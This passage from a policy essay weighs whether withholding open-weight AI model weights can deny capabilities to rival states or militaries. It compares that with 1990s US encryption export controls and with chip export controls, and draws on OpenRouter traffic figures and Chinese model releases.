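Zhipu's GLM seems to have taken customers mainly from other Chinese companies, not from Anthropic as the post concludes. The five Chinese developers together had a slightly smaller share of the traffic at the end of June than at the beginning. GLM's rise was also smaller than the table suggests, because it did not start from zero. The post's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the total.

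Fable was already offline on Monday, June 15, but GLM-5.1's traffic that day was only 50 billion tokens, below its usual level. GLM traffic jumped on June 16, when GLM-5.2's weights came out. The better model seems to have drawn more developers to GLM than the shutdown did. The order may still have reduced Anthropic's business, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and might have kept gaining users.

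Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter long before June. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported that in February they had 61 percent of the traffic going to its ten most-used models. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones, and that American companies had sent Chinese models more than 30 percent of their tokens every week since February 8, with a peak of 46 percent. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this share had reached a record 58 percent by mid-July. Some of that increase could reflect lost trust after the order, but Fable was available again by then, and GLM-5.2's quality and price are enough to explain much of it.

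Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is stronger over the long run. A foreign company that saw Fable vanish overnight has a good reason to keep a model it can run itself, and one month of traffic on a site where customers can easily switch models doesn't measure that long-term effect.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software is an older example of a file that Washington tried to keep from foreigners. Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, under the same rules as missiles. From 1992 it quickly approved mass-market programs if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to almost everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message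 from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

People abroad got strong encryption in several ways:

- **Copying.** Phil Zimmermann wrote the email encryption program PGP, and after its release in 1991 it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996.
- **Printing.** The rules did not restrict books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters exported its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.
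- **Rewriting.** Two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote their own full-strength version of Netscape's security protocol in 1995. Their code later became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web came to use.
- **Buying elsewhere.** A 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong algorithms.

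Still, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 1996 that the controls had delayed the spread and use of strong encryption abroad. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and until 2000 that was often the weak version. For foreign users of American browsers, the delay lasted up to five years.

The committee found that the controls had also reduced the supply of products with strong encryption in the United States, since many companies preferred to sell one version everywhere. Some of the weakness remained after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on export-grade keys that the sites still supported.

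The Clinton administration relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

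In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to nearly every country after one review, and let programmers post public source code without a review. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned, but posting code where someone in Iran could download it did not by itself break the rule. By then, American companies had been losing sales to foreign products, online shops needed security, more than half the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and Bernstein had won before an appeals panel.

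These controls could affect other users more easily than armies, because a state with a cipher bureau could write the encryption it needed. The US government had published the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and the Soviet Union had its own standard by 1989. American intelligence agencies gained more from officials, companies and criminals who never changed the default settings.

### How far encryption resembles weights

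Both encryption programs and weights are files, so one leaked copy can supply a whole country. But weights are much harder to recreate. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely by himself from published mathematics. A volunteer in Australia could not have recreated Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reported took about 31 million hours of H100 chip time to train. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost about $60 million, before salaries and failed attempts.

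This makes withholding more promising for weights than it was for encryption, provided that nobody else publishes an equivalent. Foreign encryption came from 35 countries, while the strongest open-weight models come almost entirely from China and the United States. If both governments held back a dangerous model, Iran would have few other sources. If only the United States did, Iran could still use the Chinese models, just as foreigners could still use the Australian code under the encryption controls.

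Once an army had a sound 128-bit cipher, its encryption was strong enough that a better American product did little for the secrecy of its messages. But AI models keep improving, and a rival with last year's model may still want this year's. A restriction on weights could therefore matter again with each new generation, but only while the American open model is better than the Chinese one.

### Chips as a contrast

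Graylin and Rosenwasser also regard the chip controls as a failure, since the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. But it might have narrowed faster without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3's success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. More recently, Moonshot reportedly expected much slower releases if it lost access to rented American chips.

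There is also good evidence on the other side. Interconnects put GLM-5.2 about 6.8 months behind Claude Opus 4.5 and described as surprising the fact that the lag had not grown, given how quickly American laboratories had added computing power. China is also adapting its models to its own hardware. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released, though running a model is easier than training one. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured well by how much, and gave them a strong reason to economise and to buy Chinese hardware.

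Chip controls can work even when some chips get through. A laboratory that gets a tenth of the chips it wants has a tenth of the computing power, and it will need more for its next model, whereas a single copy of a model's weights gives it the whole model, which it can copy for free. A chip factory also takes years and many billions of dollars to build, and only a few companies can make the machines inside it.

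### Denying an army and denying a market

A restriction on a market can succeed if most customers don't bother to get round it, which is roughly how the encryption controls worked. But to deny a file to an army, a government has to stop every copy, and a PLA institute that wants a particular American model will try harder to get it than somebody installing a browser.

A PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025, while DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3. A smuggler might supply the laboratory in one trip. Chip controls therefore probably affect the PLA more by slowing the companies whose models it uses than by depriving its own units of hardware.

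Market figures like OpenRouter's do not measure what an army has gained. A PLA unit that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers does not appear in them, and neither would one that ran Ergo. Sharma is concerned about commercial and diplomatic dependence. She thinks countries that adopt Chinese models will come to rely on the next release and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that go with it. The United States could lose a great deal from that dependence without any army becoming more capable, and a rival army could gain from an American model that few others used.

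The best evidence that withholding a model can delay a military is Anthropic's own decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public. No open model could then build exploits nearly as well. About five months later, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same work, though less reliably. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, Russia, Iran and North Korea could have had the capability about five months sooner, and in a better version. When Amazon released Ergo, a stronger Chinese model was already freely available, so withholding Ergo would not have caused a comparable delay unless it is unusually good at some military task.
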